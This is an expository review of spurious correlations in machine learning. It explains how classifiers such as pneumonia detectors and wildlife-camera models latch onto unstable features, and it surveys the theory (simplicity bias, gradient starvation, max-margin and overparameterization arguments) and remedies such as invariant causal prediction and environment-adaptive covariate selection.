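# Spurious correlations that change between training and deployment

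## What it means for a correlation to change after training

A supervised machine-learning model predicts a label, such as "pneumonia" or "coyote", from an input, such as an X-ray or a photograph. Developers fit the model to examples whose labels they already know, and it learns whatever is associated with the label in those examples, such as the shape of the animal but also the bushes behind it. Some of these associations weaken or even reverse when the model is used in another hospital or region, or a few years later. Machine-learning researchers call these associations spurious correlations, and a model that relies on one can do well in testing but badly in use.

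*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The network's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients, was 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained a classifier on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. The classifier got 19% of animal photographs wrong at the cameras that supplied its training data and 41% wrong at new cameras.

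Wildlife photos and X-rays both contain clues to where they were taken. A wildlife camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes, and each spot has its own mix of species. On the X-rays, technicians place a metal token whose appearance varies by site. In the training data, 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, so recognizing the hospital helps a network predict the disease.

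### Environments, training and accuracy

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, camera, region, or year. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain why data from different environments should be kept separate. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass may vary further elsewhere. Shuffling the two collections together hides that difference and leaves only a strong overall link.

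Ordinary training shuffles examples from different environments together. It uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the predictor f with the smallest average loss over all the training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unconfident prediction. The formula doesn't include which environment each example came from.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data from a different distribution. The wildlife classifier had about 81% ID accuracy and 59% OOD accuracy.

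A core feature has the same relation to the label across the environments of interest. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this condition by defining a feature as stable if P(y | feature), the probability of the label given the feature, does not depend on the environment, and unstable if it does. A spurious correlation is an association between an unstable feature and the label that holds in the training data, and the unstable feature is called a spurious feature.

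### New environments and new proportions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describe training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of domains:

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d  and  P_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of data within domain d, and the weight q_d is that domain's share of the data. Only the weights change between training and testing.

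In domain generalization, the training and test domains do not overlap. For example, a developer might train a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another hospital. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain is present in training and only the proportions change. For example, a filter for toxic comments has to work on comments that mention any of several demographic groups, some of them rare in the training set. The usual aim is a low error on the worst-performing group. Real problems can combine the two types of shift. In one WILDS dataset of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions of the world.

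The formula also shows that ERM can neglect small domains. The average loss on P_train is the sum of q_d times the average loss in domain d, so a domain that supplies 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight. A model can fail completely in that domain with little effect on its average loss. To catch such failures, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. They often form the groups by combining the label with the spurious feature: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, and camels on sand.

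### What exactly changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is deployed on. An older classification sorts shifts by splitting the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y into either P(x) P(y | x) or P(y) P(x | y).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the new hospital may have younger patients, but the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray is the same as before. Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same, as when pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray. In the remaining case, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Differences in labelling practice can cause this. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the labelling software counted X-rays from one hospital system as positive even if the radiologist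 only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two systems.

Label shift complicates the definition of a core feature. Suppose a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of other patients at every hospital. If 34% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a patient there with the shadow has pneumonia with a probability of about 67%. If only 1% have pneumonia, the probability is about 4%. P(y | shadow) therefore differs greatly between the two hospitals solely because their pneumonia rates differ. To avoid this complication, theoretical work often holds the label proportions fixed, as does the worked example below.

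Spurious correlations do not fit neatly into the older scheme, because the answer depends on what counts as x. A photograph of a cow on a beach would have been labelled "cow" in training too, had the training set contained one, so if x is the whole photograph, only P(x) has changed. If x is the background alone, P(y | x) has changed, because sand went with the label "camel" in training. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench*, avoid this ambiguity by analysing features instead of whole inputs. They consider features z that play no part in determining the label, write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, and distinguish two cases.

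Diversity shift comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as a background that no training camera ever recorded. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels. Writing S for the set of unshared values and T for the set of shared ones, they measure the two shifts as

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

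Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either distribution. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls diversity shift a generalization of covariate shift, since the process that produces the labels stays the same in both. But covariate shift can occur without diversity shift. If the only change is that the new hospital sees more of a kind of patient already present in training, that is covariate shift, but D_div is zero because no value of z is new.

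Datasets differ greatly in how much of each shift they contain. Ye and colleagues estimate that the wildlife photographs mostly show diversity shift, whereas Colored MNIST shows correlation shift. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits that researchers tinted so that colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in testing.

### A worked example: the scanner mark

Correlation shift is the more dangerous of the two for a classifier that relies on a feature, as a small example shows. Half of a hospital's patients are ill (y = +1) and half are well (y = −1). The classifier sees two features, each either +1 or −1. The core feature c, a shadow on the lung, agrees with the label for 80% of patients at every hospital. The mark m, which the scanner leaves on the image, agrees with the label for 95% of patients in the training data, because staff there sent most ill patients to one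 scanner and most well patients to another. Given the label, c and m are independent, so among ill patients, for example, knowing the mark doesn't help predict the shadow.

Independence means that the evidence from the two features adds up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "ill" and "well". The equal numbers of ill and well patients contribute log(0.5/0.5) = 0, which leaves

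log ( P(y = +1 | c, m) / P(y = −1 | c, m) ) = c · log(0.80/0.20) + m · log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.39c + 2.94m

The most accurate classifier predicts "ill" when this sum is positive and "well" when it is negative. If the features agree, the sum is 4.33 in their shared direction. If they conflict, it is 1.56 in the direction of the mark. So the prediction always follows the mark, and the shadow affects only the confidence, which is 98.7% when the features agree and 82.6% when they conflict. With enough data, ERM arrives at this rule because no other use of the two features makes fewer errors in training.

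The accuracy of the rule is simply the rate at which the mark agrees with the label, whatever that rate happens to be.

| Hospital | Accuracy when following the mark | Accuracy when following the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, mark agrees 95% of the time | 95% | 80% |
| New hospital, mark uninformative (50%) | 50% | 80% |
| New hospital, mark agrees 20% of the time | 20% | 80% |

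At the last of these hospitals, the classifier is less accurate than a coin flip. For a patient with a shadow on the lung and the "well" mark, it reports an 82.6% probability of being well, when the true probability at that hospital is 6%. Testing on held-out patients from the training hospital would not have revealed this problem, because the mark agrees with the label 95% of the time for them too.

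In Ye and colleagues' terms, D_div is zero at both new hospitals because both marks were already in use at the training hospital. D_cor is 0.45 at the hospital where the mark is uninformative and 0.75 at the one where it mostly points to the wrong class. If the new hospital had bought scanners that leave a third mark, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be zero, and the training data would not determine what the classifier does.

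Splitting the training data into groups by label and attribute already exposes the problem. If the attribute agrees with the label at rate γ, the two groups where they agree have γn/2 of the n examples each, and the two where they disagree have (1 − γ)n/2 each (*Understanding Domain Generalization*, 2024). With 10,000 patients and γ = 0.95, there are 4,750 ill patients with the "ill" mark, 4,750 well patients with the "well" mark, and 250 patients in each mismatched group. The classifier that follows the mark is right about all 9,500 patients in the large groups and wrong about all 500 in the small ones, so its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A classifier that followed the shadow would score 80% in every group. Milder versions occur with real images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues divided celebrity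 portraits into four groups by hair colour and sex. A model they trained by ERM to recognize blond hair reached only 37.8% accuracy on the worst group.

Correlation shift also fits the mixture formula, with each of the four groups as a domain. Moving from the training hospital to the one where the mark agrees 20% of the time is then a subpopulation shift in which the mismatched groups grow from 5% of patients to 80% and nothing else changes. Accuracy at any hospital made up of these four groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. This is the argument for using worst-group accuracy to measure robustness. The guarantee holds only if someone has identified the right spurious feature and the distribution of patients within each group is the same at every hospital.

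The outcome is almost inevitable in this example because the shadow is an imperfect guide and the mark supplies information that the shadow lacks. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) object in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this cannot be the whole explanation, because networks rely on backgrounds even in tasks where the object's shape alone determines the label. The log-odds argument does not explain that reliance.

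### Two senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two quantities. It can arise by coincidence or, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes, through confounding by an external variable. In an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a bird's characteristics determine both what people call it and where it lives, so name and habitat correlate although neither causes the other.

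Much of machine learning instead calls a correlation spurious when it is unstable, whatever the cause. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence present during development and absent in deployment.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, and moonlight does not move the sea, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is dependable enough to predict tides. Conversely, rain causes road accidents, but how many depends on the roads and the drivers, so a model fitted in one city may predict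 poorly in another. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers and found that 44% judged correlations by whether they generalize to unseen data, while 4% used a causal definition. Others appealed to relevance, harm or likeness to human judgment, and some papers fell into several categories. From here on, "spurious" means unstable.

A drawback of this choice is that a correlation is spurious only relative to a set of environments. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which set they have in mind, and point out that if every conceivable distribution counted, every correlation would be spurious. The choice of set matters in practice. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray predicts a collapsed lung. This correlation may well hold at every hospital, but it changes with the stage of care. As Zech and colleagues note, a model that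 detects tubes could still miss the untreated patients who arrive in an emergency department.

A change in a correlation does not always do harm. If the scanner mark agreed with the label 85% of the time at a new hospital, the correlation would have changed, but following the mark would still be more accurate than following the shadow. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a narrower definition that includes only relationships that improve ID performance but damage OOD performance. This report uses a wider definition, so whether a spurious correlation does harm has to be shown separately with evidence.

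### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis can prove when training will favour an unstable feature, but only for data that satisfy its assumptions, such as the independence of shadow and mark above. In experiments with planted correlations, the experimenter sets the agreement rate by hand and tests trained networks. This makes the cause of a failure clear, but the results don't show how often such rates occur in practice. Benchmarks of natural shift and field studies in hospitals and at wildlife cameras measure real drops in accuracy, but several things usually change at once, and it can be hard to tell how much of a drop is due to a spurious correlation. Head-to-head trials compare remedies with ERM on the same data. Comparisons across many models test whether those with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. They often do, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in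 *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is because most of the leading benchmarks lack the harmful correlation shifts they are supposed to test.

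## Mathematical analysis of why models use unstable features and when this does harm

The scanner example does not explain why a model relies on the background when an animal's shape determines the label by itself. In that case, many predictors fit the training data perfectly, and some of them ignore the background. The predictor a model learns depends on the training procedure.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. It starts from small random weights, computes the gradient of the average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. The analysis below depends on which features lower the loss in the first steps and how much gradient is left for the other features afterwards.

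### Features that are easy to learn

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple predictors even when more complex ones fit equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In the dataset it analyses, one coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. A second coordinate, the slab, is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so separating them takes two thresholds. Either of these coordinates alone determines the label, and the remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise.

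The first steps of training treat the two coordinates differently. The label times the linear coordinate averages 1 over the data, so each of these steps increases the weight on it. The label times the slab coordinate averages 0 if −1 and +1 are equally common, so a small step along it barely reduces the loss. For a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, Shah and colleagues proved that after a number of steps that does not grow with d, the test error is close to zero and the weights on the linear coordinate have a size of about 2/√k. The slab weights have barely moved and are smaller by a factor of roughly √d. The theorem assumes small initial weights, fixed output weights, the hinge loss and a number of examples at least proportional to d². It holds even if the slab coordinate separates the classes by a much wider gap than the linear coordinate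 does.

Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are the simple ones, which the theorem does not establish. The hypothesis is plausible when a background colour competes with a shape. They also found simplicity bias in larger networks. They trained four standard image networks on handwritten digits stacked on photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Scrambling the photographs after training had no effect on the predictions, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the complex ones were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, though they reached 100% once it was removed. Simplicity bias can therefore lower in-distribution accuracy too, which the scanner example could not show.

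Later proofs cover other settings. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a general definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and prove that these networks have it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core signal in which the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, so neither coordinate reveals the label on its own. It proves that in a two-layer ReLU network, a spurious feature with the strongest possible correlation suppresses the learning of this signal, even with as much data as the network would need to learn the signal alone. Preliminary evidence suggests that at a constant, weaker correlation, the network learns the signal later and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided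 Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a spurious feature is learned faster early in training. However, the proof assumes that this feature is both frequent and stronger than the core feature, so part of the conclusion is built into the assumptions.

### The gradient fades once most examples fit

Learning the spurious feature first does harm mainly because it slows the learning of the core feature. This slowdown comes from the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification. For a given example, let m be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label, which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label.

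In a hypothetical training set of 100 examples, a core feature agrees with the label every time and a spurious feature agrees 95 times, with both features coded as ±1. Under logistic loss, each example contributes 0.5 to the gradient on the core weight at the start, when every margin m is 0, for a total of 50. If the network fits the spurious feature first, that feature's weight grows until the 95 examples that raise it balance the five that lower it, at log(95/5) ≈ 2.94. Each of the 95 then contributes 0.05 and each of the five contributes 0.95, so the gradient on the core weight falls to 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5, less than a fifth of its initial value. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the five exceptions.

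*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, in a model where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned it into a definition. Let s_j be the strength of feature j in the training data and z_j* the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz_2* / d(s_1²) < 0

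so that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. The paper proves this inequality whenever s_1² > s_2² and the two features are coupled, meaning that they share training examples. The proof needs a very wide network whose output is nearly linear in its weights (the neural tangent kernel regime), two classes, two weakly coupled features, and a small penalty on the weights. In a small demonstration with a 500-unit network, a slight shift of the data points made one coordinate sufficient to separate the classes, and the network then ignored the other. Longer training and the common regularizers did not change this. Penalizing the squared outputs of the network instead of its squared weights did, because that penalty removes the coupling from the equations.

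The network must still fit the five exceptions, but a large one can do so one at a time, using details that identify each example, without learning the core feature. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe how the model fits the majority, the loss flattens, and the model then overfits the remaining minority. They avoid this by modeling p(x | y), the distribution of whole inputs given the label. A model of whole inputs must capture the shape as well as the background, so the training signal for the shape persists.

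The strength of the effect also depends on training settings. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks rely less on spurious features when trained with large learning rates. They suggest that confident mistakes on the exceptions help explain this. By the formula above, such mistakes keep an example's gradient close to its maximum.

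### The max-margin argument

If training continues until a linear classifier separates the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards one particular solution, the max-margin classifier. This is the weight vector w with the smallest norm ‖w‖ that satisfies y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether it uses a spurious feature even in tasks built to be easy. They imposed five conditions:

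- the core features determine the label;
- their distribution is the same in every environment;
- core and spurious features are independent given the label;
- the spurious feature takes only two values in training, −B and +B;
- the input simply lists the core and spurious features side by side.

In the simplest such task, where the single core feature equals y, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature however large the majority is. The margin condition is w_core + B·w_sp ≥ 1 for the majority and w_core − B·w_sp ≥ 1 for the minority, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0.

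Real images differ in one respect. Their core features have many dimensions, and the norm needed to separate the classes grows with the number of training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs and took it as given, without proving it. Let w_all be the smallest vector that separates all the examples by core features alone, and w_min the smallest that does so for the minority examples only. Because the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much less than ‖w_all‖. The classifier can therefore save norm by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features for what remains. With B = 1 and r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, the max-margin classifier satisfies

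1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is below 1/16, w_sp exceeds 0.5. Flipping the background of a majority example with a margin of exactly 1 then reduces its margin by more than 1, so the classifier gets it wrong. As the groups become equal in size, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces w_sp towards zero.

Even where the max-margin classifier is safe, training may stop long before reaching it. At the start all examples have about the same loss, so in the four-point task the first steps move w_sp in proportion to (2p − 1)B, where p is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Later steps have to undo this with much smaller gradients. Nagarajan and colleagues proved for linear classifiers under the exponential loss that the spurious feature's contribution relative to that of the core features shrinks only as 1/ln t with training time t, so halving it requires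 squaring the training time. Their upper bound on this ratio includes the factor ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero without a correlation and 2.94 at p = 0.95. To isolate this effect in neural networks, they duplicated majority examples until these outnumbered minority examples ten to one. The networks came to rely more on the spurious feature, even though duplication leaves the margin conditions unchanged.

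*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also attributes shortcut learning to the preference for large margins. It shows that, in a linear task where the stable feature determines the label, this preference can make a model rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, even when the model is not overparameterized. It proposes a loss that instead favours equal margins on all examples. This discourages use of the shortcut, which raises the margin on most examples but lowers it on the exceptions, while a perfect stable feature can give every example the same margin.

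### Memorizing the exceptions

An overparameterized model has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020) studied what such models do when the core feature is noisy. In their linear model, the core feature is the label plus noise of variance σ_core², and the spurious feature is an attribute a plus noise of variance σ_spu², where a equals the label for most examples. Each example also has N pure noise features. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a weight along one example's noise vector changes almost only that example's prediction. They call this memorizing the example, and each memorized example increases the norm of the model's weights.

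The norm then works like a budget. A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorize only the minority, and Sagawa and colleagues construct one with

‖w‖² ≤ γ_1² + γ_2 n_min/σ_noise²

A classifier that uses only the core feature must memorize a constant share of all n examples, because its noise spoils predictions in every group:

‖w‖² ≥ γ_3 n/σ_noise²

Here the γs are constants and σ_noise² sets the size of the noise vectors. If n_min is far below n, the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature.

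The resulting theorem has demanding conditions. The majority must make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, with at least 100 examples in the minority. The core feature must have σ_core² ≥ 1, the spurious feature must be almost free of noise, and the noise vectors must not be too large. For N large enough, the error on the worst group is then at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With σ_core² = 1, the core feature points the wrong way for about 16% of examples. In the smallest dataset that meets the conditions, a classifier therefore has to memorize about 32,000 examples if it uses the core feature, but only 100 if it uses the spurious one. If there are no noise features and the groups are reweighted to count equally, the worst-group error stays below 1/4 in the limit of infinite data.

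Less extreme data show the same pattern. On the celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues gave each group equal total weight in the loss and varied the network's width. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the widest ones exceeded 60%, although average error improved with width. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose background usually matches the type of bird, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6% and the best overparameterized one had 42.4%. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the researchers removed the spurious feature's signal or made the groups equal in size, which links the damage to that feature.

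This argument also predicts that discarding majority examples will work as a simple correction but reweighting will not. Reweighting does not affect the max-margin classifier, because every example must satisfy the same condition whatever its weight. Discarding majority examples changes the classifier, because one that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorize. An overparameterized network trained on 3.4% of the portraits, chosen to balance the groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

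### Unstable features can lower the error

These results concern how a model comes to rely on a spurious feature, not whether the reliance does harm. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) measures both reliance and harm in a linear model where the label depends only on the core features and noise. Its measure of reliance, C, is the covariance between the true label and the model's output after the core features are replaced with an independent draw. With enough data, ordinary least squares has C = 0 on average, but ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖², does not. The penalty favours spreading weight over correlated features. For example, two identical features with weights of ½ each give the same prediction as one with weight 1, but with half the squared norm.

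The penalty λ that minimizes in-distribution error falls in a range where C is positive and still rising with λ, so the model that performs best in distribution relies partly on the spurious feature. The proof assumes Gaussian data, uncorrelated core features with equal variances, and many more examples than features. Out of distribution, this reliance does harm. If core and spurious features become independent, and outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), or 0.4 for C = 0.6. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that a simple overparameterized model, with random fixed features and trained output weights, behaves like ridge regression even at λ = 0. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues about overparameterization, but not about explicit penalties, which improved performance on the worst group in their overparameterized models. In their setting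 a penalty discourages memorizing the exceptions, whereas least squares in the linear model has nothing to memorize.

The case for unstable features is stronger when the data omit a cause of the outcome. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use the model

Y = C1 + C2 + ε_Y  and  X = C1 − C2 + ε_X

where C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent standard normal variables. C1 and C2 cause Y, but the data contain only C2 and X. X does not cause Y. It is a proxy for C1, as a laboratory measurement may be for a hidden state of the body.

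The best prediction of Y from C2 alone is C2 itself. The residual is C1 + ε_Y, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Adding X as a predictor helps because X + C2 = C1 + ε_X, which is a noisy measurement of C1. Because C1 and ε_X have equal variance, the best estimate of C1 is half this measurement, and the prediction becomes C2 + (X + C2)/2 = 1.5·C2 + 0.5·X. The residual is then C1/2 − ε_X/2 + ε_Y, and the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5.

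Now keep both predictors fixed and change the environment. The same residuals give the new errors.

| Change in the new environment | Error with C2 alone | Error with C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance v added to X | 2 | 1.5 + 0.25v |
| Mean of C1 shifts by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + 0.25δ² |
| Noise added to C2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance v added to C1 | 2 + v | 1.5 + 0.25v |

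Extra noise in X makes the proxy less useful, and at v = 2 using it no longer reduces error. A shift in the mean of C1 makes the proxy more useful, because it hurts both predictors but hurts the one without the proxy more. At δ = 2 the error is 6 without the proxy and 2.5 with it. Restricting a model to observed causes does not guarantee stability here, since the average of Y for a given C2 changes with the mean of C1.

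Zuo and Wang fit the predictors on pooled environments that already contain such shifts, so their curves differ from the table. The coefficient on X is then V/(V + q), where V is the variance of C1 in the pooled data and q is the average variance of ε_X. This coefficient is ½ with unperturbed data and about 0.46 with their main simulation settings. With those settings, the proxy stops improving predictions at a noise variance of about 3.9 instead of 2.

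### Choosing features from unlabelled data

No fixed choice of features is best in every row of the table, so Zuo and Wang let the choice depend on the environment. Their algorithm, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), first fits one predictor for each candidate subset of the input variables, or covariates, on all the labelled training data. It then records each predictor's error in each training environment, along with a summary of that environment's covariates, such as their standard deviations and correlations. It uses these records to learn a rule that maps a summary to a subset, or to weights for averaging the predictors. In a new environment, the rule needs only the summary, which can be computed without labels. A second version, for data with many covariates, replaces the list of subsets with a weight between 0 and 1 on each covariate.

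In simulations of the model above, EACS had an average error of 2.11 across shifted environments, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. EACS needs training environments in which the proxy fails; without any, its error was 2.42, the same as for always using X. With only five environments per type of shift and very noisy training outcomes, its error was 2.80, compared with 2.49 for always using X.

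The gains on real data were smaller. One application predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78, and ordinary least squares had 35.08. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only variables whose relation to the outcome passes a test of stability, kept none and had an error of 47.44. A regression that lets every coefficient vary with the summary did best, at 30.37. The other application predicts log income from census records, with the US states and Puerto Rico as its 51 environments. EACS had an error of 0.6140 and least squares 0.6165, a difference of 0.4%, which is small compared with the variation between groups of states. The regression with varying coefficients did about as well as EACS, at 0.6134. But when both methods used a simpler, fixed summary, that regression's average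 error rose to 1.18, mainly because its error in Alaska was 24.11, while EACS's error there was 0.89. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, which affected EACS less because it can only choose among or shrink coefficients that it has already fitted.

Under some shifts, no rule of this kind works. Adding noise of variance v to either C1 or X raises the variance of X by v and leaves the variance of C2 and its covariance with X unchanged. The covariates therefore have the same distribution in the two environments. At v = 4, the predictor that uses X has an error of 2.5 in both, whereas the predictor without it has an error of 6 in the first environment and 2 in the second. It is therefore better to keep X in the first and drop it in the second, but no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two. Choosing correctly requires knowing whether C1 or X is likely to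 change, or collecting some labels.

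## Mathematical analysis of learning only what is stable

Training data separated by environment can show which relations between features and the label have already changed. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Such a predictor is difficult to find because the training environments may be too few or too alike to reveal every unstable relation.

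### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. A set V of covariates is invariant if, for every pair of environments e and e′,

P_e(Y | V) = P_e′(Y | V)

The direct causes of Y form such a set if no environment changes how Y responds to them and no hidden variable affects both them and Y. Environments may differ in any other way, for example in how common each cause is. In a linear model, the condition means that a regression of Y on V has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in every environment.

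Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests every subset of the covariates for invariance and returns the variables that all the passing subsets share. If each test rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every variable that ICP returns is a direct cause. This holds because the full set of direct causes passes the test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, the variables shared by all passing subsets must belong to it. The guarantee does not cover how many of the direct causes ICP will find, and it may find none.

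A small example shows how this depends on the environments. Let Y = X1 + ε and X2 = Y + η, so X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. In the first environment, X1, ε and η are independent normal variables with variance 1. The second environment differs as shown.

| Change in the second environment | Sets that pass with unlimited data | ICP returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | ∅, {X1}, {X2}, {X1, X2} | Nothing |
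| Variance of η rises to 3 | ∅, {X1} | Nothing |
| Variance of X1 rises to 2 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| Both | {X1} | X1 |

If only the variance of X1 changes, data from the two environments cannot show that X2 is unstable, because X2 depends on Y in the same way in both. Regression on both variables gives 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 in each environment, with a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. A developer who picked the most accurate invariant set would therefore keep X2. In a third environment where X2 = −Y + η and X1 has variance 1, that predictor has an error of 3.5, compared with 2 for always predicting the mean. ICP avoids this mistake by taking the intersection of all invariant sets, but this also makes it discard X1 when only η changes.

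Peters and colleagues proved that in linear Gaussian models, ICP can recover all the direct causes if there is a separate intervention on each covariate. A single second environment is also enough if it randomly changes the noise in every covariate at once. ICP doesn't require knowing which variables an environment affects. Developers can also create environments by splitting one dataset, as long as they split it by a variable that Y does not influence. The number of subsets to search is a practical obstacle, since 20 covariates already have more than a million. Peters and colleagues suggest first discarding most covariates with a sparse regression.

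### Arbitrary and bounded shifts

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that regression on an invariant set of covariates V is optimal in the worst case. Among all predictors, it has the smallest maximum squared error over the test distributions that keep P(Y | V) as it was in training. If the covariates outside V in any such distribution are replaced with pure noise, the regression on V has the same error as before, and no other predictor can do better on the altered data. Every other predictor therefore has a worst-case error at least as large.

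The theorem requires P(Y | V) to stay the same in the test environment, which training data cannot confirm. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful result about unseen environments is possible without some assumption of this kind. They also compared average errors in a model where the coefficient linking Y to one of its effects varies randomly between environments. If the coefficient averages zero, the invariant regression has a lower average error than a regression on the pooled data. Otherwise, its average error is lower only when the coefficient varies enough.

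Other results narrow the guarantee further. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using every stable covariate is not always the best choice in the worst case when shifts alter some covariates arbitrarily but leave the mechanisms behind the others intact. The paper gives a condition on the causal graph under which using all of them is best, and otherwise estimates the worst-case error of each subset. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that an image classifier that depends only on core features and minimizes the training loss is also optimal in a new environment, provided that every combination of core features there also occurred in training. The theorem therefore covers a familiar animal against a new background, but not an animal of unfamiliar shape.

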